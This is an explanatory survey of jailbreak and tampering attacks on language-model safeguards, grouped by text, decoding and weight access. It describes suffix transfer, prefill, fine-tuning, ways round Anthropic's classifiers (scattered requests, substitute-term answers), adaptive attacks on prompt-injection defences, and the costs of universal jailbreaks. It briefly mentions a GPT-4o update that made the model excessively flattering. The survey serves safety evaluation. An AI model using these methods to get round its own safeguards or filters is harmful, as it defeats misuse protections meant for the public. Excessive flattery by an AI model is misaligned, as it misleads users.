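# Attacks on language-model safeguards through prompts, decoding and weights

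## Safeguards and the three kinds of attacker access

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it a small piece at a time. Some companies run their models as online services, and others publish the trained model for anyone to download. A model that can explain chemistry or write software can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so developers add safeguards, which are anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Getting past safeguards with a cleverly written request is called a jailbreak, and altering the model itself is called tampering.

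Attackers differ in which parts of a system they can change, and those parts are called the attack surface. Someone typing into a chat window controls only the text they enter. A programmer who runs the model through a developer interface may also control how the model generates its response. A person with a copy of the model on their own machines can change its learned parameters, known as weights. The way a model turns an input into a response determines what each kind of access adds.

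### From probabilities to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which might split into "com", "put" and "ation". At each step the model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability of the whole response is then the product of the next-token probabilities:

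$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each factor depends on them, so a different opening changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

The weights determine these probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule $D$, uses them to pick each token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called temperature. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance, and a temperature of zero gives the same behavior as greedy decoding.

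Suppose that, for some harmful request, a model puts 97% of its probability on opening tokens that begin a refusal and 3% on others. Greedy decoding will begin a refusal every time. Plain sampling will begin some other way in 3 responses out of 100, and over 50 independent tries the chance of at least one such opening is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or about 78%. The weights and the request are the same in both cases. (A response that does not open with a refusal may still turn out harmless, so this is a chance of a different start and not of a harmful answer.)

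A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's response. Its tokens replace the ones the model would have sampled first, and the model continues from them as if it had written them. Prefilling therefore belongs with the decoding rule, because the attacker controls how the response is generated, even though they do so with text.

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, treat a text generator as a function that takes the input, the model and the generation settings and returns a probability distribution over responses. An attacker can try to get a different response by altering any of these three arguments.

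### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Some safeguards are built into the weights. Refusal training, the most common, adjusts $\theta$ so that the model declines harmful requests with high probability. Two other methods limit what the model knows. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or they can apply unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove a capability or a body of knowledge from a finished model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is the main argument for filtering the data first.

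Other safeguards operate outside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical AI assistant. A classifier checks every incoming request and rejects the harmful ones. A second classifier checks the request and the response together and can block the response before the user sees it. Both log what they stop. An account that keeps sending suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. When the developer learns of a new jailbreak, it adds the example to the training data for the assistant and the classifiers. This layering, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "defence-in-depth", means that if one safeguard fails, another may still catch the request.

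*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained network with its weights, and a system as the model built into an application with an interface, filters and a deployment context. The distinction matters here because refusal training goes wherever the weights go, while an external filter, a classifier that the provider runs on inputs or outputs, stays on the provider's servers. A developer can publish a filter alongside downloadable weights. Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but they add that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter.

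So a claim that "the safeguards held" should specify which safeguard worked. It may mean that the model declined, or that the model complied and a filter caught the answer. Only the first outcome is evidence of how a downloaded copy would respond.

### What the attacker may choose

The three permissions differ in how many of the three arguments the attacker may set.

With text-only access, the attacker chooses $x$ but cannot change the provider's weights or decoding rule. The attacker may send one message or many, in any language or format, and may learn from the answers.

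With decoding access the attacker chooses $x$ and $D$. That covers the temperature, the sampling method, rules about which tokens may appear, and prefill.

With weight access, the attacker chooses $x$, $D$ and $\theta$. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, but an attacker can also edit the weights directly. Someone who runs the model can also change its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing each token. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups changes to activations and weights together as model tampering.

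The more familiar labels differ from this division because they describe what the attacker can see. In common usage, which *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) follows, a black-box attacker sees only responses, a grey-box attacker also sees partial signals such as token probabilities, and a white-box attacker has the parameters and architecture. In the white-box jailbreaks that paper discusses, the attacker reads the weights to compute an effective prompt and then sends it, without changing the model. Bucknall and Trager use separate categories for inspecting a model's internals and modifying them.

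Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort attacks differently again, by the highest access needed at any stage, including planning. A prompt that takes weight access to discover therefore counts as a training attack, even though the attacker delivers it as ordinary text. That is a sensible way to judge how hard an attack is to prepare, but which safeguards it must get past depends on what the attacker changes at the moment of use. Readers who see a model described as "robust to white-box attacks" should check whether the tester used the weights to compute prompts or changed the weights themselves, because a model can resist such prompts and still lose its refusals after a little fine-tuning.

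The three permissions nest. Take one fixed model with weights $\theta_0$ and default decoding rule $D_0$, and one harmful goal. Let $S(x, D, \theta)$ be the probability that the response meets the goal. The best that each attacker could possibly do is

$$V_{\text{text}} = \sup_{x} S(x, D_0, \theta_0)$$

$$V_{\text{decoding}} = \sup_{x,\, D} S(x, D, \theta_0)$$

$$V_{\text{weights}} = \sup_{x,\, D,\, \theta} S(x, D, \theta)$$

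where "sup" is the highest value that any allowed choice reaches or approaches. An attacker with decoding access can always leave $D$ at its default, and an attacker with weight access can always leave $\theta$ alone. Every option open to the more restricted attacker is open to the less restricted one, so

$$V_{\text{text}} \le V_{\text{decoding}} \le V_{\text{weights}}$$

The inequality ranks the three values but does not show how far apart they are. For a model with no working safeguards, all three may be near one. If "any $\theta$" is taken literally, $V_{\text{weights}}$ is uninformative, since the attacker could overwrite the file with a different, unsafeguarded model. A useful version limits the attacker's training examples and computing time. The order still holds as long as the attacker is allowed to leave the weights unchanged. Such limits matter in practice because, as Casper and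 colleagues write, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so tamper resistance (the degree to which safeguards survive changes to weights or activations) can at best make undoing them onerous.

If a text prompt beats a model's safeguards, anyone who holds the model's weights can use it too. But attacks through decoding or fine-tuning might still work even if no prompt could beat the safeguards.

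### Two limits on the ordering

The argument compares attackers who face the same fixed model, but in practice they often do not. An online service may filter both the user's text and the model's responses, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an interface can hide such layers from the user. Someone who downloads the weights uses the model without them. For example, a customer might fine-tune a model through a provider's service until it never refuses, but still receive its responses through the provider's output filter. That customer may get less help with harmful requests than someone who sends plain text to an unfiltered copy of the original model. This does not violate the inequality, even though the customer has more control over the weights, because the two people are attacking different systems.

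*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests whole services through their prompt interface, one prompt and one response at a time, without access to weights, system prompts or the workings of the safety classifiers. Its designers expect systems with guardrails to be more resilient than the models alone would be. A good score therefore applies to the service as it ran during the test, not to the same model's weights if the developer publishes them or someone steals them.

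The inequality also concerns the best attack that exists, while a test measures only the best attack that the testers found. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ such strings. Nobody can search them all, so the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Two lower bounds need not be in the same order as the true maximums. A team with an ingenious prompt and a clumsy fine-tuning run may well record a higher success rate for the prompt, and Che and colleagues' measurements include a case in which the best prompt-based attack did better than the best tampering attack.

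A tester with weight access can partly remedy this by also running the text attacks and reporting the best result for each request. The reported figure then cannot fall below the figure from text attacks alone, though both may still be far below the true maximum.

Even among tests limited to text-only access, some search for attacks more thoroughly than others. The MLCommons benchmark leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, lets attackers revise their prompts after seeing the responses, and lets some use the weights to optimise prompts, but excludes fine-tuning and prefill. Its stated reason is to focus on jailbreaks that come from the model's own behaviour rather than from outside manipulation. This choice is defensible for a study of prompts, but it means the results don't cover two of the three permissions.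 The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which threat actors they have in mind, and what they assume about them, when setting out what their safeguards must achieve, because a robustness figure is hard to use without that information.

### Access routes in practice

Real products hand out the permissions in bundles, and the provider's view of what happens changes with the bundle.

| Access route | What the attacker controls | What the provider still sees and can do |
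|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The text of the messages, which the application inserts into its own instructions | Every message and response, linked to an account; it can filter, log, suspend and ban |
| Developer interface with generation controls | The text, usually including the application's instructions, and those decoding settings that the interface exposes | The same traffic and the chosen settings; it can withdraw a setting or close the account |
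| Fine-tuning service | The training examples, then the text and the exposed settings for the resulting model; no direct hold on the weights | The uploaded examples and all later traffic; it can screen both and stop serving the altered model |
| Downloaded weights | The input, the decoding rule, the activations and the weights | Nothing by default; it cannot switch filters back on or recall copies |

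The developer interface gives an attacker more control than the chat window. Verma and colleagues note that consumer applications typically don't expose this interface to end users. A programmer with access can set the temperature and related parameters, bias the choice of particular tokens, and automate thousands of attempts. The provider still processes every attempt. It also decides which controls to offer, so "decoding access" through a commercial interface is nearly always partial.

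A fine-tuning service gives a restricted form of weight access. The customer supplies examples, the provider runs the training, and the altered model stays on the provider's machines behind any filters the provider uses. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs, though their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. The software vendor Tessl reports on its blog, a source that deserves some caution, that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock.

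Downloaded weights are the extreme case, partly because a provider can patch a service after each new jailbreak but cannot fix the weaknesses in copies people already have. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

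An attacker who has permission to change a model's weights may still lack the hardware to do it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors even in a compressed format, at an upfront cost of about $200,000 before servers. Attackers can rent the hardware, though, and small models run on a personal computer. Cost therefore limits who can use weight access on the largest models but does little to protect smaller ones.

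### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response judged harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, spell out what goes into the number. There is a set of $n$ harmful requests $P_i$, a system with particular settings that returns a response $R_i$ to each attacked request, and a judge $J$, human or automatic, that marks each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. With one response per request,

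$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i;\, P_i)$$

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, the rate counts goals met, not attacks that worked. If a tester tries each request 50 times and counts it as a success when any try succeeds, the rate goes up without any improvement in the attack. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number used in one published comparison. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. With 50 samples per request and a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study had reported 31% for single tries, with a different judge. The *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers get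 past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, and that figure likewise depends on the number of attempts.

The judge also makes errors. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $\text{TPR}$ of the truly harmful responses and a share $\text{FPR}$ of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate in the single-try case is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two equally vulnerable systems, both with $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rate is 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. Their analysis covers attacks through prompts and system settings, but not attacks on weights or through fine-tuning. Those need a different setup, and their success rates also depend on how much training the attacker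 did and on what data.

A high rate shows that a model refuses less, not that it can do more harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates two arguments for safety for this reason. The first is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is that the model has the capability but mitigations block its use. An attack that removes every refusal defeats the second argument but doesn't affect the first. A small model without refusals will try to answer a question about weapons, but its answer may be useless or wrong.

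The requests themselves can blur the distinction further. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that the earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly harmless. Successful attacks using such prompts are therefore little evidence of danger of any kind.

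Better-designed tests therefore measure compliance and ability separately. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models under fine-tuning and other tampering, scores both the harmfulness of a model's responses and its general capability after the attack, since tampering can reduce a model's abilities as well as weaken its safeguards. Che and colleagues score models with refusal training by how far they comply with harmful requests. They score models that went through unlearning by how many hazardous-biology questions they answer correctly, since an attack on these models succeeds only if it brings that knowledge back.

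## Attacks that use text alone

An attacker with text-only access has to search for a string that works, guided only by the system's replies. This is harder than attacking an image classifier, where the attacker can change every pixel very slightly and measure which changes bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a small rewording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. A refusal also reveals very little about how close the attempt came to succeeding.

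The provider can also see the search. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known algorithm needs about 256,000 queries to produce one 20-token string. If a provider flags one attack message in twenty and bans an account after ten flags, the account will last about 200 messages on average. Attackers can open more accounts, so bans make a search slower and more expensive but don't stop it. Bans are less effective against attackers who need few attempts or do most of their searching outside the provider's system.

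### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two explanations for why prompts get past refusal training. They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. In simplified form, training looks for the weights that maximise

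$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(z)]$$

Here $r$ is a reward based on human preferences, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, KL measures how far the new model has moved from it, and $z$ is ordinary text of the kind the model first learned from. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. Only the reward can favour a refusal directly. The other two terms keep the model close to what it would otherwise have written, so they work against refusal when a prompt makes it a very unnatural continuation.

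Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual encoding, language or format without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by trying 30 prompting methods, including controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety testing and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the requests when they were sent plainly, and Claude gave none. The best method, a combination of several simple ones, raised this to 94% on GPT-4, and a similar combination raised it to 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. That success rate is high partly because each request had 28 chances to succeed, but on 317 further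 requests, at least one of the three strongest methods still worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

The evidence for competing objectives comes from small changes to the prompts. A set of rules about the form of the reply got GPT-4 to answer 25% of the requests, and reversing the rules got it to answer none. The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4, 38% on Claude and 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't decode the requests. GPT-4 was easier to attack this way because it was better at decoding them. Wei and colleagues didn't score whether the answers were correct, and they could only confirm their explanations indirectly because the models were closed.

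They also argued that training against known attacks would leave models open to others. This was already true of Claude v1.3. It refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless question framed the same way, but other methods worked on every request. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues found much the same with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model against a collection of attacks. Their own attack succeeded against it on all the requests they took from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

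Wei and colleagues' claim that larger models would not fix the problem by themselves also has support. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared models' capability scores with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an $R^2$ of 0.097, which means that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies leads the red team (a group that attacks systems to test them) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). His result gives little reason to expect models to become safer as they become more capable, but it doesn't show that they become steadily easier to jailbreak either.

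Recent results further qualify the idea that refusing harmful requests inherently conflicts with helping with harmless ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model also handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI was testing its own product, but if the results are accurate, earlier models were some way from the best available compromise between refusing and helping, and better training could improve both.

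### What the attacker searches with

The oldest method is to reword the request by hand. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to attack a guarded Claude model. The participants tried role play, codes, text inside images and splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. Those who wrote the most successful reports used simpler methods, either rephrasing the question until it sounded harmless or getting very long answers in the hope that they would include some of the wanted detail.

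People are still surprisingly good at attacking models with text alone. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with an automated search on a subset of the tasks. The search succeeded on 69% of those tasks and the participants on 100%. The participants' figure pools all their successes, so a typical participant may not beat the search.

Automated attacks usually use another language model to write the prompts. It proposes prompts, the target responds, a scorer grades the responses and the attacking model revises its prompts. Nasr and colleagues built two versions of this loop. One used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model after each round of scores. The other kept the better prompts in a pool and had a model suggest variations. Neither version needs the target's weights, but both need a useful score, which is hard to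 get from a bare refusal. Testers at UK AISI use a similar approach. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes them sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system that had declined a request about a lethal mixture, until it produced the instructions.

Attackers can also spread an attack over a long input or a long conversation. Each message in a conversation may look harmless by itself and become harmful only in light of the earlier ones. A long input gives an attacker room to hide a request among harmless material, or to include many examples that make the model more likely to comply. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes tests with attackers that adapt over several turns. If the attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. OpenAI ran these tests without its production filters, so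 they measure what the model does by itself.

### Strings from someone else's model

An attacker can hide the search for an attack string from a provider by running it on a different model. They download an open-weight model, use its weights to compute a string that defeats its refusals, and then send the same string to a closed service. The string is often near-nonsense text added to the end of a request. Researchers call it "transfer" when the string also works on the second model.

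This attacker holds weights, but the wrong ones. Write $\theta_A$ and $D_A$ for the open model's weights and decoding rule, and $\theta_0$ and $D_0$ for the target's. The attacker computes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, S(x, D_A, \theta_A)$$

and then hopes that $S(x^*, D_0, \theta_0)$ is also high. The gradients, which show how to adjust the string, describe the open model. Nothing in them registers a feature that only the target has, such as a later round of refusal training. And since $x^*$ reaches the target as ordinary text, its success there can never exceed $V_{\text{text}}$, the best that any text attacker could do. A downloaded model improves the attacker's guesses about what to type and gives them no further hold on the target.

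Why such strings transfer at all is a fair question. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, took four open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters and computed 10,000 strings on each, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They looked at the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that largely determines whether it refuses. They obtained it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Call it $v$. If $a_p$ stands for the activations for a request and $a_{p+s}$ for the same request with the string added, the string's push away from refusal is

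$$\Delta = \langle a_p, v\rangle - \langle a_{p+s}, v\rangle$$

Strings with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that initially activated the refusal direction less were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less, explaining at most about 5% of the variation in whether a string built for one worked on the other. Some strings failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

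Ball and colleagues also found that strings computed on Llama 3.2, which resists such attacks fairly well, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than strings computed on Qwen did on Llama. If this pattern holds for larger models, it puts attackers at a disadvantage, because they will usually be transferring strings from a weakly defended open model to a better-defended closed one.

Recent results also show that attack strings transfer unevenly between models. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), strings from an open model succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models stayed low. All of these targets are well behind the current generation. *Snare* (2026) tests a case that should be much easier for the attacker, because the two models share nearly all their weights. The researchers adapted open models by training a small set of added parameters,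 and strings that had worked on the originals then succeeded on none of the requests. The adaptation was designed to defeat such strings, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect. But the result shows that strings that work on a close relative of the target can still fail on the target. Nasr and colleagues, who had full access to several of the models they attacked, still call gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend searching with ordinary text.

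### What a filter adds to the task

An external filter gives the attacker a second problem. Let $F_{\text{in}}(x)$ be 1 if the provider's filter blocks the prompt and 0 otherwise, let $F_{\text{out}}(x,y)$ do the same for the response, and let $U(y)$ be 1 if the response is of real use for the harmful goal. The probability that a prompt succeeds is then

$$S_{\text{system}}(x) = \big(1 - F_{\text{in}}(x)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(1 - F_{\text{out}}(x,y)\big)\,U(y)\Big]$$

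where the average runs over the responses the model might give. The attacker has to get past the model's refusals and the filter and still receive something useful. These demands pull against each other. Disguising the request and the answer helps with the filter, but a model that has to decode a disguised question and write in disguise has less capacity left for the chemistry.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much two attacks of this type reduced a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The higher score under the first attack is less reassuring, because a better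 disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built the filters from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They used a model without refusal training to write example requests and answers of both kinds. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the prompt. The other reads the response as the model writes it, estimates at every token how likely the full response is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high.

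They targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. A single answer is less useful to a novice, who needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If each step has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use the 60% figure in a toy model of this kind, only as an illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can retry the ones that fail.

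Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack the system, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer against the key details that an unrestricted model would supply. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half of that detail, though nine contained answers to more than six. One report seemed to succeed until the researchers found a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had fired.

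The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with a narrower focus on chemical weapons. On a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Participants in the bounty programme spent their 4,720 hours testing the earlier system, not this version with its low refusal rate. The 86% baseline also applies only to the automatically generated jailbreaks. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded only 14% of the time against a Claude model with refusal training and no filters, because many participants had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model scored just 16%. Adding the input filter reduced the success rate to 2%,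 and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

Later testing turned up two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, which got them past the input filter. They could also have the model answer in substitute terms, so that the output filter, which never saw the prompt, had no way of knowing what the answer was about. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This worked better but cost half as much again to run, so they put a small classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass on only what looked suspicious. In the final version a linear probe does the screening. At each token it computes

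$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ holds activations that the guarded model has already computed, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of such a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Their comparison of the four systems counts an attack as high-risk if it gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight target questions:

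| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

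The cost savings are large and credible. The gain in robustness from the first row to the last is less certain because the counts are tiny. If testers found 14 attacks in total across two equally breakable systems, the newer one would account for at most one of them about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty rules between rounds. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail. The two-stage system also passed that test in the bounty programme, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

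Wei and colleagues also argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weak filter will miss whatever only the model can read. The failure of the output filter that couldn't see the prompt and Sharma and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers caught more attacks both fit this argument well. But the probe, which is about as simple as a classifier can be, did almost as well on recorded jailbreaks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It can do this because it works from the guarded model's own activations, which carry that model's understanding of the text. A filter therefore needs access to enough understanding to recognize an attack, but some of that understanding can come from the model it protects.

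### Attackers who know the defence

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of old jailbreaks against it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think such tests are close to worthless. They designed an adaptive attack for each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

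Many of these defences address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model still attempts the same actions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about MELON and 95% of the time when given its full design. Defences against jailbreaks did no better. One, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks written with reinforcement learning and 96% of those found with gradients.

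Four of the 12 were external filters. Three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) let through more than 90% of the attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. This doesn't mean Anthropic's filters are just as weak, because the filters and the tests differ. Apart from Model Armor, whose workings are secret, the detectors are small classifiers far less capable than a Claude model. The attacking program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, so it could track its progress, while someone using a closed service normally sees only whether a message went through. And a prompt injection succeeds if it triggers one unwanted action, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had to extract detailed answers to a list of questions.

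Anthropic's programme was adaptive in that participants knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. But they were paid once their answers reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to seek more.

### How long it takes an expert

UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it is more useful to measure how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards than whether they can be broken. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies reports times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, probably for the same comparison. The effort also varies a great deal by subject, which a single "time to jailbreak" for a model would hide. Davies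 reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so developers have evidently put their strongest protection around a few topics.

Results from 2026 are similar. In February UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May The Star reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many turns. According to the security vendor Penligent's second-hand account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, published in July, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before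 launch, some within hours, though the testers had far more information about the system than a customer would.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The non-profit built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber requests alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using it would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

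GPT-5.6 Sol thus looks secure in FAR.AI's test, but if Penligent's account is right, UK AISI broke its model family's safeguards within hours. Both results can be true, because FAR.AI simulated a low-effort attacker who recombines public techniques, and withheld some attacks, while UK AISI used experts with inside information. FAR.AI also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Strong safeguards seem to have made the best-defended systems too hard for casual attackers to break, and a skilled team still needs about a working day.

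OpenAI's published refusal rates for Astra measure how often it refuses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. They can't be converted into expert hours, because a red-teamer learns from each refusal and changes the next prompt. According to the system card, the fixed prompts came from attacking models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which gives a newer model an advantage. OpenAI took half of them from an attacking model it had kept out of training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned the patterns of the attacking models it trained against. That was a sensible precaution, and the high scores are evidence of better refusal training.

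## Attacks that control how the response is generated

An attacker with decoding access can send a harmful request in plain words and change the procedure that picks the response. One formula covers most of the controls. At step $t$ the model gives each token $v$ a logit $z_t(v)$, and the decoding rule picks that token with probability

$$q_t(v)=\frac{m_t(v)\,e^{z_t(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} m_t(u)\,e^{z_t(u)/T}}$$

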